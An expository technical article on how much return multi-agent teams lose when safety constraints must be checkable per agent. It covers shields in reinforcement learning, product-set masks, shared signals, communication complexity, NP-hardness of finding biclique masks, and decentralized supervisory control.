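# How much capability is lost when safety constraints must be checkable per agent

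## Safety rules that can be checked one agent at a time

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, programs or machines that act in the same environment. Agents that work towards a shared goal form a team. Common examples are warehouse robots that fetch shelves, rescue drones, and trains that share a rail network. At each step every agent chooses an action, and these choices together form the team's joint action. Whether a step is safe often depends on the joint action. For example, a robot can safely move into an empty cell unless another robot enters it at the same moment.

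The joint safe set contains all the joint actions that satisfy the safety constraint in a given state. The constraint must also cover the future, so the set excludes any joint action that leaves the team with no safe way to continue, even if nothing goes wrong immediately. For example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down well before the edge.

An overseer can keep a team inside the joint safe set with a joint check, which examines the whole joint action before allowing it, or with per-agent rules, each of which an inspector can check using only one agent's actions and observations. Such a rule is usually a mask, the set of actions that one agent may take at a given moment. If every agent picks freely from its mask, the possible joint actions form a product set (also called a rectangle or Cartesian set). For example, the masks {left, stay} and {up, stay} allow four joint actions, and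 they keep the team safe only if all four are in the joint safe set. Masks may therefore have to exclude some safe and valuable joint actions, because masks that allowed them would also allow a dangerous one.

### Shields

Much of the evidence on this loss of capability comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Designers can penalise unsafe actions, but the agent has to incur a penalty before it can learn to avoid one, and even a trained agent is not guaranteed to act safely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed adding a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions both during and after training. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a formal safety specification and a simplified model of the environment.

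The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It first marks the unsafe states. Each round then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, and the computation stops when a round adds no new states. The agent can stay safe indefinitely from any state left unmarked, and the shield permits exactly the actions that keep it in those states.

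A shield can either restrict the agent to a list of safe actions before it chooses, which is a form of masking, or let it choose freely and then replace any unsafe choice with a safe one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, says the list is simple to use with learning algorithms that accept forbidden actions as an input, and it leaves the final decision with the learner. Replacement is generally easier to add to an existing system, but it can slow exploration. It can also lead the learner to credit a reward to the wrong action, unless training credits it to the action the shield executed. Both kinds of shield should follow the principle of minimum interference, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety.

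*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shielding to teams of learning agents. Its central shield checks the team's joint action and, if the action is unsafe, corrects it by changing as few agents' choices as possible. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) split a central shield into local ones, one per agent, that need no communication. Minimum interference is harder to achieve with local shields, because each must decide on an action without information about what the teammates are about to do, and the same action may be harmless or disastrous depending on their choices.

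### A two-agent example

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give about the smallest case in which this matters. Two agents each pick 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. Adalat and colleagues assume the team reward favours (1,0). To quantify the loss, suppose the rewards are 10 for (1,0), 1 for (0,0) and 0 for (0,1).

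A joint check blocks (1,1) and allows the other three joint actions, so the team can earn 10. Unilateral masks permit an action only if it is safe whatever the teammates do. Action 1 is safe for either agent only when the other picks 0, so both masks exclude it. Each agent can then only pick 0, and the team earns 1.

The designer can instead restrict only agent 2, giving agent 1 the mask {0,1} and agent 2 the mask {0}. The product set is then (0,0) and (1,0), both safe, and the team earns 10 again. An inspector can still check each agent alone, and for agent 2 only needs to check that it never picks 1. Adalat and colleagues arrive at this repair through a contract, a set of promises, one per agent, that they certify together. In this example, the team lost nine points because the masks were poorly chosen, not because the agents were checked separately.

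Masks cannot keep all three safe joint actions, however. To keep (1,0), agent 1's mask must contain 1. To keep (0,1), agent 2's mask must contain 1. With both in place, (1,1) gets in too. That leaves five pairs of non-empty masks that are safe:

| Agent 1's mask | Agent 2's mask | Safe joint actions kept | Best return | Shortfall against joint check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0} | 1 of 3 | 1 | 9 |
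| {0,1} | {0} | 2 of 3 | 10 | 0 |
| {0} | {0,1} | 2 of 3 | 1 | 9 |
| {1} | {0} | 1 of 3 | 10 | 0 |
| {0} | {1} | 1 of 3 | 0 | 10 |

The last column is the optimality gap, which is the best return under a joint check minus the best return under per-agent rules. Return is the reward that the team accumulates. The third column measures permissiveness, or how many safe joint actions the rules still allow. Permissiveness can be a poor stand-in for return, though it is convenient because measuring it requires no knowledge of the rewards. The rules in the second and third rows are equally permissive, yet one has no gap and the other has a gap of 9. The rules in the fourth row allow only one joint action and also have no gap.

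This problem also affects practical methods. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) builds local shields by selecting the largest product set that fits inside the safe joint actions. In the example here, two product sets tie for largest, so a tie-breaking rule that ignores reward would determine whether the team can earn 10 or 1. Adalat and colleagues measure permissiveness slightly differently, as the share of an agent's available actions that its mask keeps. They choose not to optimise it because, they argue, a large mask can keep many low-value actions while excluding the valuable coordinated ones. Permissiveness still matters when the best joint action is unknown in advance or changes, both of which the example rules out by assumption.

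The lopsided masks worked because safety can be ensured when only one agent gives way. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern for two agents. Given a set of acceptable joint actions, an agent's action is robust if the result is acceptable whatever a cooperative partner chooses. If one agent has at least one robust action, it can confine itself to its robust actions and leave the partner free to pick any action that belongs to some acceptable joint action. Unilateral masks make both agents give way, which is more than safety requires.

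Sometimes neither agent has a robust action. Qi and colleagues give the example of two robots and two charging bays, each with room for one robot. Going left succeeds only if the other robot goes right, and vice versa, so unilateral masks would be empty and the robots could not act. Giving one robot the mask {left} and the other {right} solves the problem, but someone has to assign the roles beforehand. Two robots that run the same deterministic program from the same position will choose the same bay. Qi and colleagues connect this with news reports of driverless cars from a single company that blocked one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots.

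### Three causes of loss

Per-agent rules can come with a lower return for reasons that have little to do with one another. Published comparisons often mix them.

**Independent choice** causes the loss in the example above. The permitted joint actions must form a product set, but the joint safe set may not be one. This loss can occur even if every agent observes everything and acts as well as its mask allows.

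**Limited observation** arises when an agent cannot tell which state the team is in and so cannot tell which mask should apply. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example with two agents that each have two actions. In one state they must choose the same action, and in another they must choose opposite actions. Agent 1 can distinguish the states, but agent 2 cannot. If the designer fixes agent 1's action and expects agent 2 to adapt, no action is safe for agent 2 in both states, because each state requires a different one. If the designer instead fixes agent 2's action and lets agent 1 adapt, a safe rule exists. If neither agent could distinguish the states, no pair of masks would be safe.

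A joint check with access to the true state would handle all of these cases, but part of its advantage would come from better information rather than from seeing the joint action. A fair measurement of how much capability is lost when agents choose independently gives the joint check and the per-agent checks the same observations.

Yang and Yoshida's experiments show how large the effect of observation can be. They placed two agents on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles and had each agent pick at random from the actions its local shield allowed. With the less conservative of their two shields, both agents reached their targets in 29.5% of runs when they could see nothing around them, 90.6% when they could see one cell away, and 92.9% when they could see two. No collisions occurred at any distance. In 32.5% of the runs where the agents could see nothing, the shield could not offer any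 action guaranteed to be safe. Differences in learning cannot explain the improvement, because the agents chose at random.

**Learner failure** is the case in which the rules allow a good policy (a policy being an agent's way of choosing actions) and the agents do not find it. It needs no safety rule at all. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, consider two cooperating agents with full observation, each choosing *a* or *b*. The team earns 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the agents choose *a*. The expected reward is

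2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p* − *q* + 3*pq*.

The rate of change of the team's expected reward with respect to *p* is 3*q* − 1, which is negative when *q* is below one third. An agent whose partner chooses *a* less than a third of the time therefore improves the team's reward by choosing *a* less often itself. If both agents start below one third, each drives the other's probability of choosing *a* lower, and they settle on (*b*,*b*) with a reward of 1, half the best possible reward. A single learner that controlled both actions would not get stuck this way.

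In a related pattern called relative overgeneralization, learners drift towards a mediocre joint behaviour because its results worsen less when a partner deviates. In a two-agent gridworld in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best policy was to move to one cell as fast as possible, but ordinary learners tended to stay at a worse one where a partner's mistakes did less harm. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) found in experiments that chance can also lead independent learners to settle on a poor result. This can happen even when learning would, on average, move them towards the best one, because some joint actions appear too rarely in a finite sample. Coordinating which actions the agents tried during training raised the probability of reaching the optimum by 10 to 20%.

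The optimality gap compares the best return available on each side, so it excludes learner failure. An experiment that trains two teams and compares their scores includes learner failure, which can bias the result in either direction. A restrictive shield may prevent the exploration an agent needs to find the best policy but, as Adalat and colleagues point out, it may also make the problem easier. In the two-agent example, agents that pick at random from {0,1} and {0} earn 5.5 on average, while agents confined to {1} and {0} earn 10. A team trained under tight masks can therefore outscore one trained under a joint check, even though its best possible return is no higher.

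### Why an overseer may want per-agent rules

If the best return under a joint check is never lower than under per-agent rules, the case for per-agent rules has to rest on other grounds, such as communication. Melcer and colleagues gave two reasons in 2022 why a central shield needs communication. The obvious one is that an agent's safe actions may depend on what the others are choosing at that moment. For example, if safety requires an even number of agents to pick some action, they must either communicate before every step or agree on a joint action in advance.

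The other reason is that a shield often keeps a record of what has happened, and this record can depend on actions that an agent did not observe. Suppose several agents each control a water valve and can see the flow through every pipe but not the position of the other valves. If water flows through an open valve only some of the time, a dry pipe may mean that the valve is closed or that it is open and nothing came through. An agent may then be unable to work out what state the shield is in. So a local shield that works without communication needs a safe product set, and each agent must also be able to update its own copy of the record from what it observes.

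Masks also make it clearer which agent is at fault. When both agents in the two-agent example pick 1 under a joint check, neither has broken a rule of its own, so the overseer has to decide which one to correct. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe a blue agent and an orange agent side by side in a corridor, where blue stays put and orange moves left into it. Their shield makes orange stay where it is and penalizes it because its action was changed. But their written safety condition would also have allowed both agents to move left if there was room, and the penalty would then have gone to blue. With masks, the overseer only has to check whether each agent stayed within its own set of actions.

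The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, whereas ten masks have 50 entries between them. But Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method starts from a finished central shield and then divides it, so it still requires the exponential computation before the agents start to act. Their shield for avoiding collisions between two agents on a grid had 71,130 states before they removed the redundant ones. Per-agent rules avoid the joint search altogether only if designers can write or verify them without first building the central shield.

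The remaining advantage is that each agent depends less on its teammates, and it is the only advantage that a clever choice of masks can lose. The review of shields includes a demonstration in which a delivery drone shares its airspace with a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the safety guarantee holds whatever the second drone does. Unilateral masks provide the same kind of protection within a team. With masks {0} and {0}, the joint action is still safe if either agent malfunctions and picks 1.

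With {0,1} and {0}, agent 1 no longer prevents (1,1) just by following its own rule. If agent 2 malfunctions and picks 1, agent 1 can also pick 1 without breaking its rule. The team recovered its nine points by having agent 1 rely on agent 2. A central shield would block (1,1) as long as both agents' commands pass through it. If the connection fails, or one agent's commands bypass the shield, the other agent has no rule of its own to fall back on.

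## How much freedom independent permissions remove in a single decision

In the two-agent example, the team lost nine points under one pair of masks and none under another. For a single decision in which every agent observes everything, elementary mathematics is enough to calculate how much a team must lose even with well-chosen masks. This loss depends largely on what the designer knows when choosing the masks.

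### When the designer knows the best joint action

If the designer knows in advance which safe joint action is best, each agent's mask can contain only that agent's part of it. The product set then contains only that joint action, so the team does as well as it would under a joint check, and the optimality gap is zero. This argument works for any number of agents and any safety constraint. Adalat and colleagues prove a similar result for contracts that run over many steps.

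In 2022, Melcer and colleagues described the trivial way to split a central shield, which is to pick one safe joint action in advance for every situation. Such an action always exists, because a central shield never leaves the team without a safe option. They looked for something better because agents with only one permitted action cannot explore or improve their return. To choose these actions well, a designer would already have to have solved the problem that the agents are supposed to learn to solve.

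### When the best joint action changes

Return to the two agents for whom only (1,1) is unsafe, and suppose that (1,0) pays 10 half the time and (0,1) pays 10 the other half. Whichever of them is not paying 10 pays 0, and (0,0) always pays 1. Both agents see the current rewards before they act, but the designer has to fix the masks beforehand. The average returns follow by simple arithmetic:

| Rule | Return when (1,0) pays 10 | Return when (0,1) pays 10 | Average |
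|---|---|---|---|
| Joint check | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Masks {0,1} and {0} | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Masks {0} and {0,1} | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Masks {1} and {0} | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Masks {0} and {1} | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Unilateral masks {0} and {0} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best fixed masks leave a gap of 4.5. If (1,0) is the valuable joint action with probability *p* instead of one half, the gap is 9 times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. It is largest at *p* = 1/2, when the designer cannot predict which joint action will be valuable, and shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

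A one-bit signal shared by both agents is enough to eliminate the gap. Suppose the signal is 0 when (1,0) is valuable and 1 when (0,1) is. When it is 0, the first agent uses the mask {0,1} and the second uses {0}. When it is 1, they swap masks. The team earns 10 every time, and an inspector with a record of the signal can still check each agent separately. Both agents see the rewards in this example, so the rewards themselves could serve as the signal.

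The agents must read the same bit. If agent 1 reads 0 and agent 2 reads 1, both masks contain action 1, so the agents can choose (1,1). A missing bit is less dangerous than a wrong one because an agent that receives nothing can fall back on {0}, which is safe whatever its teammate does, and the team loses only reward.

The bit is valuable because it carries information about the rewards. A coin toss that both agents can see would let them switch between the two lopsided pairs of masks, but they would still average 5.5. A shared coin is more useful against an opponent who decides which joint action is valuable. If the opponent knew the masks, it would always pick the joint action they exclude, and the team would earn 1. If the agents chose between the lopsided pairs with a shared coin toss hidden from the opponent, they would average 5.5 whatever the opponent did.

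*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) measures this advantage by the price of uncorrelation, which is the ratio of what a team can guarantee against an opponent when its members share a random signal to what it can guarantee when they randomise separately. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each pick one of *m* numbers, and the team wins only if all three match. Teammates who share a secret random number can guarantee a win with probability 1/*m*, while teammates who pick separately can guarantee only 1/*m*². With *n* players in total, including the opponent, the ratio can reach *m*^(*n*−2). In other games the ratio is 1, which means the shared signal gives the team no advantage.

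### Taking turns and sharing a budget

Suppose that at most one of *n* agents may act at a time, as when several trains need the same stretch of single track. At each decision, one agent, drawn at random, has an action worth 1. A joint check lets that agent act, so the team earns 1. With fixed masks, only one agent can have permission to act, because two agents with permission could act at the same moment. That agent has the valuable action 1/*n* of the time, so a team of ten earns 0.1 on average, 0.9 less than with the joint check. If some agents have valuable actions more often than others, the designer should give the permission to the one that has them most often.

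Unilateral masks yield nothing here, because no agent can safely act when a teammate might act too. With three or more agents, even waiting fails the unilateral test, because two teammates could act together. The designer therefore has to allow waiting by default.

Railways have long handled this case by requiring a driver to hold a physical token to enter a single-track section. An inspector can check each driver separately, and each driver only needs to know whether they hold the token.

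A shared budget is less severe than an all-or-nothing permission, because the designer can divide it. Suppose *n* agents share a resource, such as power from a common supply, and their total use must not exceed *B*. If each agent *i* has a mask that lets it use any amount from zero to *b*ᵢ, the masks are jointly safe only if the limits *b*ᵢ add up to at most *B*, since all the agents might use their full allowance at once. Among such masks, an equal split of *B*/*n* each permits the largest volume of joint actions.

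That volume is (*B*/*n*)^*n*, while the volume of all safe joint actions is *B*^*n*/*n*!. The masks therefore keep a share of

*n*!/*n*^*n*

of the safe joint actions. This is 0.5 for two agents, 0.22 for three and 0.00036 for ten. For larger teams, each additional agent cuts the share by a factor of about 2.7.

For a team of ten, per-agent limits may reduce the return much less than they reduce permissiveness. Suppose each unit of the resource is worth the same to any agent that needs it. If every agent needs *B*/*n*, the equal split loses nothing. The worst case is when one agent needs the whole budget and the others need none. The team then gets *B*/*n* of value instead of *B*, a loss of 1 − 1/*n*, or 90% for ten agents. If *k* of the agents each need *B*/*k*, the loss is 1 − *k*/*n*, so a team of ten in which five agents need the resource loses half.

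Diminishing returns reduce the loss even in the worst case. If the resource's value grows with the square root of the amount used, and only one agent in a team of ten needs it, that agent gets 32% of the possible value from a tenth of the budget, and the loss falls from 90% to 68%. If the designer knows which agents will need the resource, an unequal split removes the loss entirely. Otherwise the limits have to change as needs change, as in adaptive splitting.

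### How long the shared signal has to be

Some constraints leave masks with no freedom. One is Melcer and colleagues' example of a rule that an even number of agents must pick some action. If any agent's mask contains both acting and waiting, that agent can make the number odd by switching. Every mask must therefore contain a single action, so fixed masks allow only one of the 512 safe joint actions available to ten agents. If each safe joint action is equally likely to be the valuable one, the team succeeds once in 512 decisions on average.

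A shared signal can restore the lost joint actions in this example too. For any constraint, suppose that *k* numbered safe product sets together contain every safe joint action. A sender who knows which safe joint action is wanted can announce the number of a set that contains it, which takes log₂ *k* bits, rounded up. Each agent then uses its mask from that set, so the wanted joint action is available and every other joint action the agents could choose is also safe.

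When *k* is as small as possible, no shorter fixed-length signal can keep every safe joint action available. Each value of the signal permits one product set of joint actions, so with fewer values, some safe joint action would never be permitted.

The team is safe even with an untrustworthy sender, as long as the agents all receive the same number and stay within the corresponding masks. Every number on the list refers to a safe product set, so a bad choice by the sender reduces the team's reward without making the team unsafe.

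Computer scientists know this construction from communication complexity, the study of how many bits separated parties must exchange to compute something together. In the standard setting, Alice holds one input, Bob holds another, and they want to know whether the pair has some property. A rectangle is a product set in the table of input pairs. The University of Toronto's *Foundations of Communication Complexity* (2014) defines the cover number as the smallest number of rectangles that cover the relevant inputs. The base-2 logarithm of the cover number is the nondeterministic communication complexity.

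Sherstov and Brown (2012), in *Nondeterminism*, explain the connection through a prover who sees both inputs and wants to convince Alice and Bob that the pair has the property. The prover sends the number of a rectangle, Alice checks that her input lies in its rows, Bob checks that his lies in its columns, and each tells the other the result. This takes two bits more than the logarithm of the cover number, and they prove that no proof system can use fewer bits than the logarithm. For a team, "has the property" becomes "is safe" and the prover becomes the sender. The two extra bits are unnecessary because the agents choose their actions after receiving the signal and can stay inside their masks.

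A cover must be large if there are many safe joint actions, no two of which fit in the same safe product set. *Fooling Sets, Rank, and Covers* (Bun, 2019) calls such a collection a fooling set. When at most one of ten agents may act, the ten joint actions in which a single agent acts form a fooling set, because any product set containing two of them would also allow both agents to act together. The cover therefore needs ten product sets, and ten are enough, so the signal takes four bits.

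The structure of a constraint strongly affects how much freedom fixed masks remove. Suppose two agents must use different radio channels, and each can choose from the same 1,024. Only 0.1% of joint actions are unsafe. But the two masks cannot have any channel in common, so the best split allows each agent 512 channels. This keeps 262,144 of the 1,047,552 safe joint actions, or 25%.

A short signal restores the rest. Two different channel numbers differ in at least one of their ten binary digits, so the sender can name such a digit and say which agent must have a 1 there. This makes 20 possible messages, which takes five bits, while naming both channels would take 20 bits. Sherstov and Brown note that without a prover, Alice and Bob would need 11 bits to establish whether two ten-digit binary numbers are equal.

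If the agents must instead use the same channel, each safe product set contains only one joint action. The signal then takes ten bits and specifies both agents' actions exactly.

| Constraint | Safe joint actions | Most that fixed masks can keep | Signal that restores all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one of ten agents acts | 11 | 2 | 4 bits |
| An even number of ten agents act | 512 | 1 | 9 bits |
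| Ten agents share 100 indivisible units | 47 trillion | 26 billion | 42 bits |
| Two agents use different channels out of 1,024 | 1,047,552 | 262,144 | 5 bits are enough |
| Two agents use the same channel out of 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 10 bits |

The budget entry comes from counting the ways to hand out all 100 units, about 4.3 trillion. No safe product set can contain two of these allocations, because giving each agent the larger of its two allowances would exceed the budget. If the resource is continuous, there are infinitely many full allocations, so no finite signal can restore them all, though one can come as close as the designer likes.

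A signal never has to be longer than a message that names the actions of all agents but one. The remaining agent can then take any action that is safe alongside them. The even-number rule requires a signal of this full length. An inspector could still check each agent separately, but the sender would have made nearly all of the agents' decisions.

Most constraints with no pattern need a signal as long as one that names an agent's action. Sherstov and Brown prove that a random table over *n*-bit inputs almost certainly needs more than 2^(*n*−1) product sets to cover it. Suppose two agents have 1,024 actions each and a coin toss decides whether each joint action is safe. A cover then almost certainly needs more than 512 product sets, so the signal needs ten bits, the same as naming one agent's action. Real constraints, such as collision rules, tend to have a simple structure, which makes shorter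 signals possible.

These figures measure how many joint actions a signal restores, but a team may not need most of them. In the channel example, suppose each channel's quality for each agent is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each agent can see its own channel qualities. On average, the best of 512 channels has a quality of 0.998, and the best of all 1,024 has 0.999. Fixed masks that exclude 75% of the safe joint actions therefore reduce each agent's return by only about 0.1%. The loss is large only when the excluded joint actions have no good substitutes.

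### Finding the largest safe product set

Even when fixed masks could perform well, the designer has to find them. For two agents, this is a known problem in graph theory. One agent's actions are points on the left, the other's are points on the right, and a line joins each safe pair. This graph is bipartite, meaning that every line runs between the two sides. A safe product set is a biclique, which is a group of points on the left that are each joined to every point in a group on the right. The lines in the biclique are the joint actions that the set allows.

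Peeters (2003) proved in *The maximum edge biclique problem is NP-complete* that deciding whether a graph contains a biclique with at least a given number of edges is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and one that did could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe to be hard.

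The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a group of 2*K* people contains *K* who all know one another. Each person becomes an action for agent 1, and each pair of acquaintances becomes an action for agent 2. A joint action is unsafe if the person belongs to the pair. Agent 2 also has ½*K*² − *K* extra actions that are always safe. If *K* mutual acquaintances exist, agent 1's mask can contain the other *K* people, and agent 2's can contain all the pairs among the acquaintances plus the extra actions. This allows *K*³ − (3/2)*K*² joint actions. Peeters shows that no safe product set can be that large if no such acquaintances exist. A fast method for finding the largest product set would therefore also solve the original problem.

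Choosing masks to maximize average return is no easier. If each safe joint action is equally likely to be the only valuable one, the average return of fixed masks is proportional to the number of safe joint actions they keep, so maximizing one maximizes the other. Peeters also cites an earlier result that the problem remains NP-complete when the lines have weights, as when some joint actions are wanted more often than others. Deciding whether both agents can have masks of the same given size is also NP-complete.

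Maximising the sum of the two mask sizes, instead of their product, takes only polynomial time, but the sum can be a poor guide to how many joint actions remain. In the channel example, masks of 512 and 512 have the same sum as masks of 1,023 and 1, yet the first pair keeps 262,144 joint actions and the second keeps 1,023. When several safe product sets are available, Adalat and colleagues compare the sums first and use the products to break ties, which would select the even split here.

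A close approximation may be no easier to guarantee than an exact answer. A designer can always fix one agent to a single action and let the other take any action that is safe with it. With the best fixed action, the result is within a factor of *n* of the largest product set, where *n* is the number of points in the graph. Manurangsi (2017), in *Inapproximability of Maximum Biclique Problems, Minimum k-Cut and Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor on every graph, assuming that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP and that the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns how hard it is to tell whether a network contains a small group of points with few links to the rest. It is still unproved, and *Flows in High Degree Places* assumed it in November 2026.

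This isn't much of an obstacle for small teams. Once the designer has fixed one agent's mask, the best mask for the other contains every action that is safe with all the actions the first mask allows. Two robots with five moves each therefore require only 31 checks, one for each non-empty mask of the first robot. Yang and Yoshida's shields, which look for the largest product set, work at this scale. With ten such robots, the same method would require about 26 trillion checks, because the designer would have to try every combination of masks for nine robots to find the best mask for the tenth.

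Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method avoids the search by starting from one safe joint action and considering each agent's other actions in turn. It adds an action to that agent's mask if every joint action this would allow is safe. The result depends on the starting joint action and the order in which the method considers the others. In the channel example, if it goes through all of agent 1's channels first, agent 1 gets 1,023 channels and agent 2 keeps only the one it started with. They describe this as giving one agent the right of way. The method is safe and quick, but agent 2's channel has an average quality of only 0.5.

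Computing how much signal a team needs on average is also hard. If (1,0) is the valuable joint action 90% of the time and (0,1) the other 10%, a sender who can encode many decisions together needs only about 0.47 bits per decision. *Exact Common Information* (Kumar, Li and El Gamal, 2014) studies the general question of how much shared randomness two separate parties need to produce a given pattern of joint outcomes. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves that two standard measures of this quantity are NP-hard to compute. Each value of the shared randomness again corresponds to a rectangle, and the proof builds on Peeters's biclique problem.

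### Time, learning and partial observation

A team that acts repeatedly can recover some of the value it would lose in a single decision. Suppose again that only one of ten agents may act, but the valuable task now waits until the right agent can do it, losing 10% of its value with each step. If the agents take turns holding the permission in a fixed order, the team earns 0.65 on average instead of 0.1. The only signal they need is a clock, which carries no information about who has the task.

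Yang and Yoshida take this further with two agents on a small grid where they can observe nothing around them. Their observations never change, so no rule based on the current observation alone can keep them safe. The shield instead spreads the known optimum over several steps. It prescribes a sequence of three safe positions for the team, and each agent follows the sequence by tracking the step. A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a system, confirmed that the agents could not reach an unsafe state or run out of permitted actions.

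A sequence of decisions can add to the loss. The procedure Melcer and colleagues use to grow masks sometimes has to reject a safe action because a teammate that did not see it could no longer tell which state the shield was in. This additional loss does not arise in a calculation for a single decision.

Using the signal requires knowing which joint action is wanted, and nobody knows this at the start of training. The cover is still useful then, because a team can try every safe joint action without leaving the joint safe set by working through the cover's *k* product sets in successive rounds, although this may take many rounds if *k* is large.

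Partial observation changes the problem most. Suppose the largest product set gives an agent the mask {a, b} in one state and {b, c} in another, and the agent can't tell the two states apart. It must use the same mask in both, which leaves only {b}, so the designer cannot choose the best product set for each state separately. Melcer and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of states, and they used a solver for logical constraints to search them. Their algorithm always stops, but it sometimes fails to find safe masks that exist. Some such failures are unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable when agents receive different observations, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case correctly.

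## Theorems on supervisors and controllers that each see part of the system

Control theorists studied partial observation long before anyone built shields. In supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s, a system produces events one at a time, such as a valve opening or a message arriving. A supervisor observes some of these events and can disable some, which stops them from happening. It cannot force an event to happen, and no supervisor can disable certain events, such as a breakdown. A specification defines which sequences of events are allowed.

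With several supervisors, each observes some of the events and can disable some of them. In the standard arrangement, an event can occur unless any supervisor disables it. Only one event happens at a time, so the supervisors cannot create a dangerous combination by acting simultaneously, as two agents with masks can. If they all saw every event, they could together permit exactly what a central supervisor permits, so any loss comes from limited observation.

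### When local supervisors lose nothing

*Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) gives the exact condition under which local supervisors can enforce a specification for the whole system without blocking any behavior the specification allows. Let *L* be the set of event sequences the system could produce and *K* the set of sequences the specification allows. Assume that *K* is not empty and that every beginning of an allowed sequence is also allowed.

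The condition has two parts. Controllability means that an event that no supervisor can disable never turns an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. Co-observability means that whenever an event must be disabled, at least one supervisor able to disable it can tell from its own observations that it must do so.

To put co-observability in symbols, write *P*ᵢ(*s*) for what supervisor *i* sees of a sequence *s*, which is *s* with the events it cannot observe erased. Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, state the condition for any number of supervisors. For every *s* in *K* and every controllable event *σ* such that *sσ* is in *L* but not in *K*, some supervisor *i* must be able to disable *σ*, and there must be

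no *s*′ in *K* with *P*ᵢ(*s*′) = *P*ᵢ(*s*) and *s*′*σ* in *K*.

The sequence *s*′ is a look-alike of *s*: a supervisor cannot tell the two apart, but the specification allows *σ* after *s*′. If every supervisor able to disable *σ* has such a look-alike, then any of them that disables *σ* after *s* also disables it after its own look-alike, where *σ* is allowed. If none of them disables *σ* after *s*, the forbidden event can happen. If co-observability holds, each supervisor can disable an event whenever what it has seen implies that the event is forbidden, and leave it enabled otherwise. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) is named after this rule.

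Under this rule, an event can be permitted even if no supervisor knows that it is safe. Ricker and Rudie give an example in which event *a* may happen at most once, and only before the second *b*. Supervisor 1 sees only *a* and disables it after its first occurrence. Supervisor 2 sees only *b* and disables *a* after the second *b*. Together they permit exactly the right sequences. Yet at the start neither knows that *a* is allowed, because supervisor 1 cannot rule out that *b* has already happened twice, and supervisor 2 cannot rule out that *a* has already happened.

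This arrangement has the same weakness as the lopsided masks in the two-agent example. If supervisor 2 stops working, nothing prevents *a* after two *b*'s, even if supervisor 1 still follows its own rule. Komenda and Masopust also mention the opposite arrangement, where supervisors disable an event when they cannot tell whether it is allowed, and one supervisor's permission is enough for it to happen. A supervisor that stops working then cannot cause harm by failing to disable an event. But in this example, *a* could never happen at the start, because neither supervisor could tell that it was allowed.

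### When the order of events matters

Suppose *a* is a backup of a computer, *b* is the installation of an update, and *c* is an automatic restore from the backup. Restoring is safe after *ab*, because the backup predates the update, but forbidden after *ba*, because the backup contains the update the restore is meant to undo. Supervisor 1 sees only *a* and can disable *a* and *c*. Supervisor 2 sees only *b* and can disable *b*. Ricker and Rudie analyse this pattern with abstract events.

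After *ba*, a supervisor must disable *c*. Only supervisor 1 can, but it sees *a* whether the string was *ba* or *ab*, so co-observability fails. Letting supervisor 2 disable *c* as well would not help, because it sees *b* in both cases.

No choice of local rules avoids the loss. To permit *abc*, each supervisor must leave its first event enabled before it has seen anything (*a* for supervisor 1, *b* for supervisor 2), and supervisor 1 must leave *c* enabled after seeing *a*. These decisions also permit the unsafe sequence *bac*, so every safe pair of supervisors has to rule out restoring even when the backup came first. If a safe restore is worth 10 and nothing else has any value, a central supervisor can earn 10 by holding back the update until the backup has run, while the local supervisors earn nothing.

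If the supervisors pool their observations only after both events have happened, they can't tell which came first. Supervisor 1 reports one *a* and supervisor 2 reports one *b* in either order. Tripakis, in *Decentralized Observation Problems*, uses the same pair of sequences to show that some distinctions are lost however the observers' records are combined.

### What a message can restore

A message sent earlier does help. If supervisor 2 reports *b* as soon as it happens, supervisor 1 sees both events in order and can disable *c* after *ba* while leaving it enabled after *ab*. The two supervisors then permit exactly what a central one would. Huang (2005) studied specifications that supervisors could enforce if they shared everything they saw, but that are not co-observable without communication. Huang defined a version of co-observability for supervisors that communicate event occurrences,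 and proved that a solution exists if and only if the specification has this property and is controllable.

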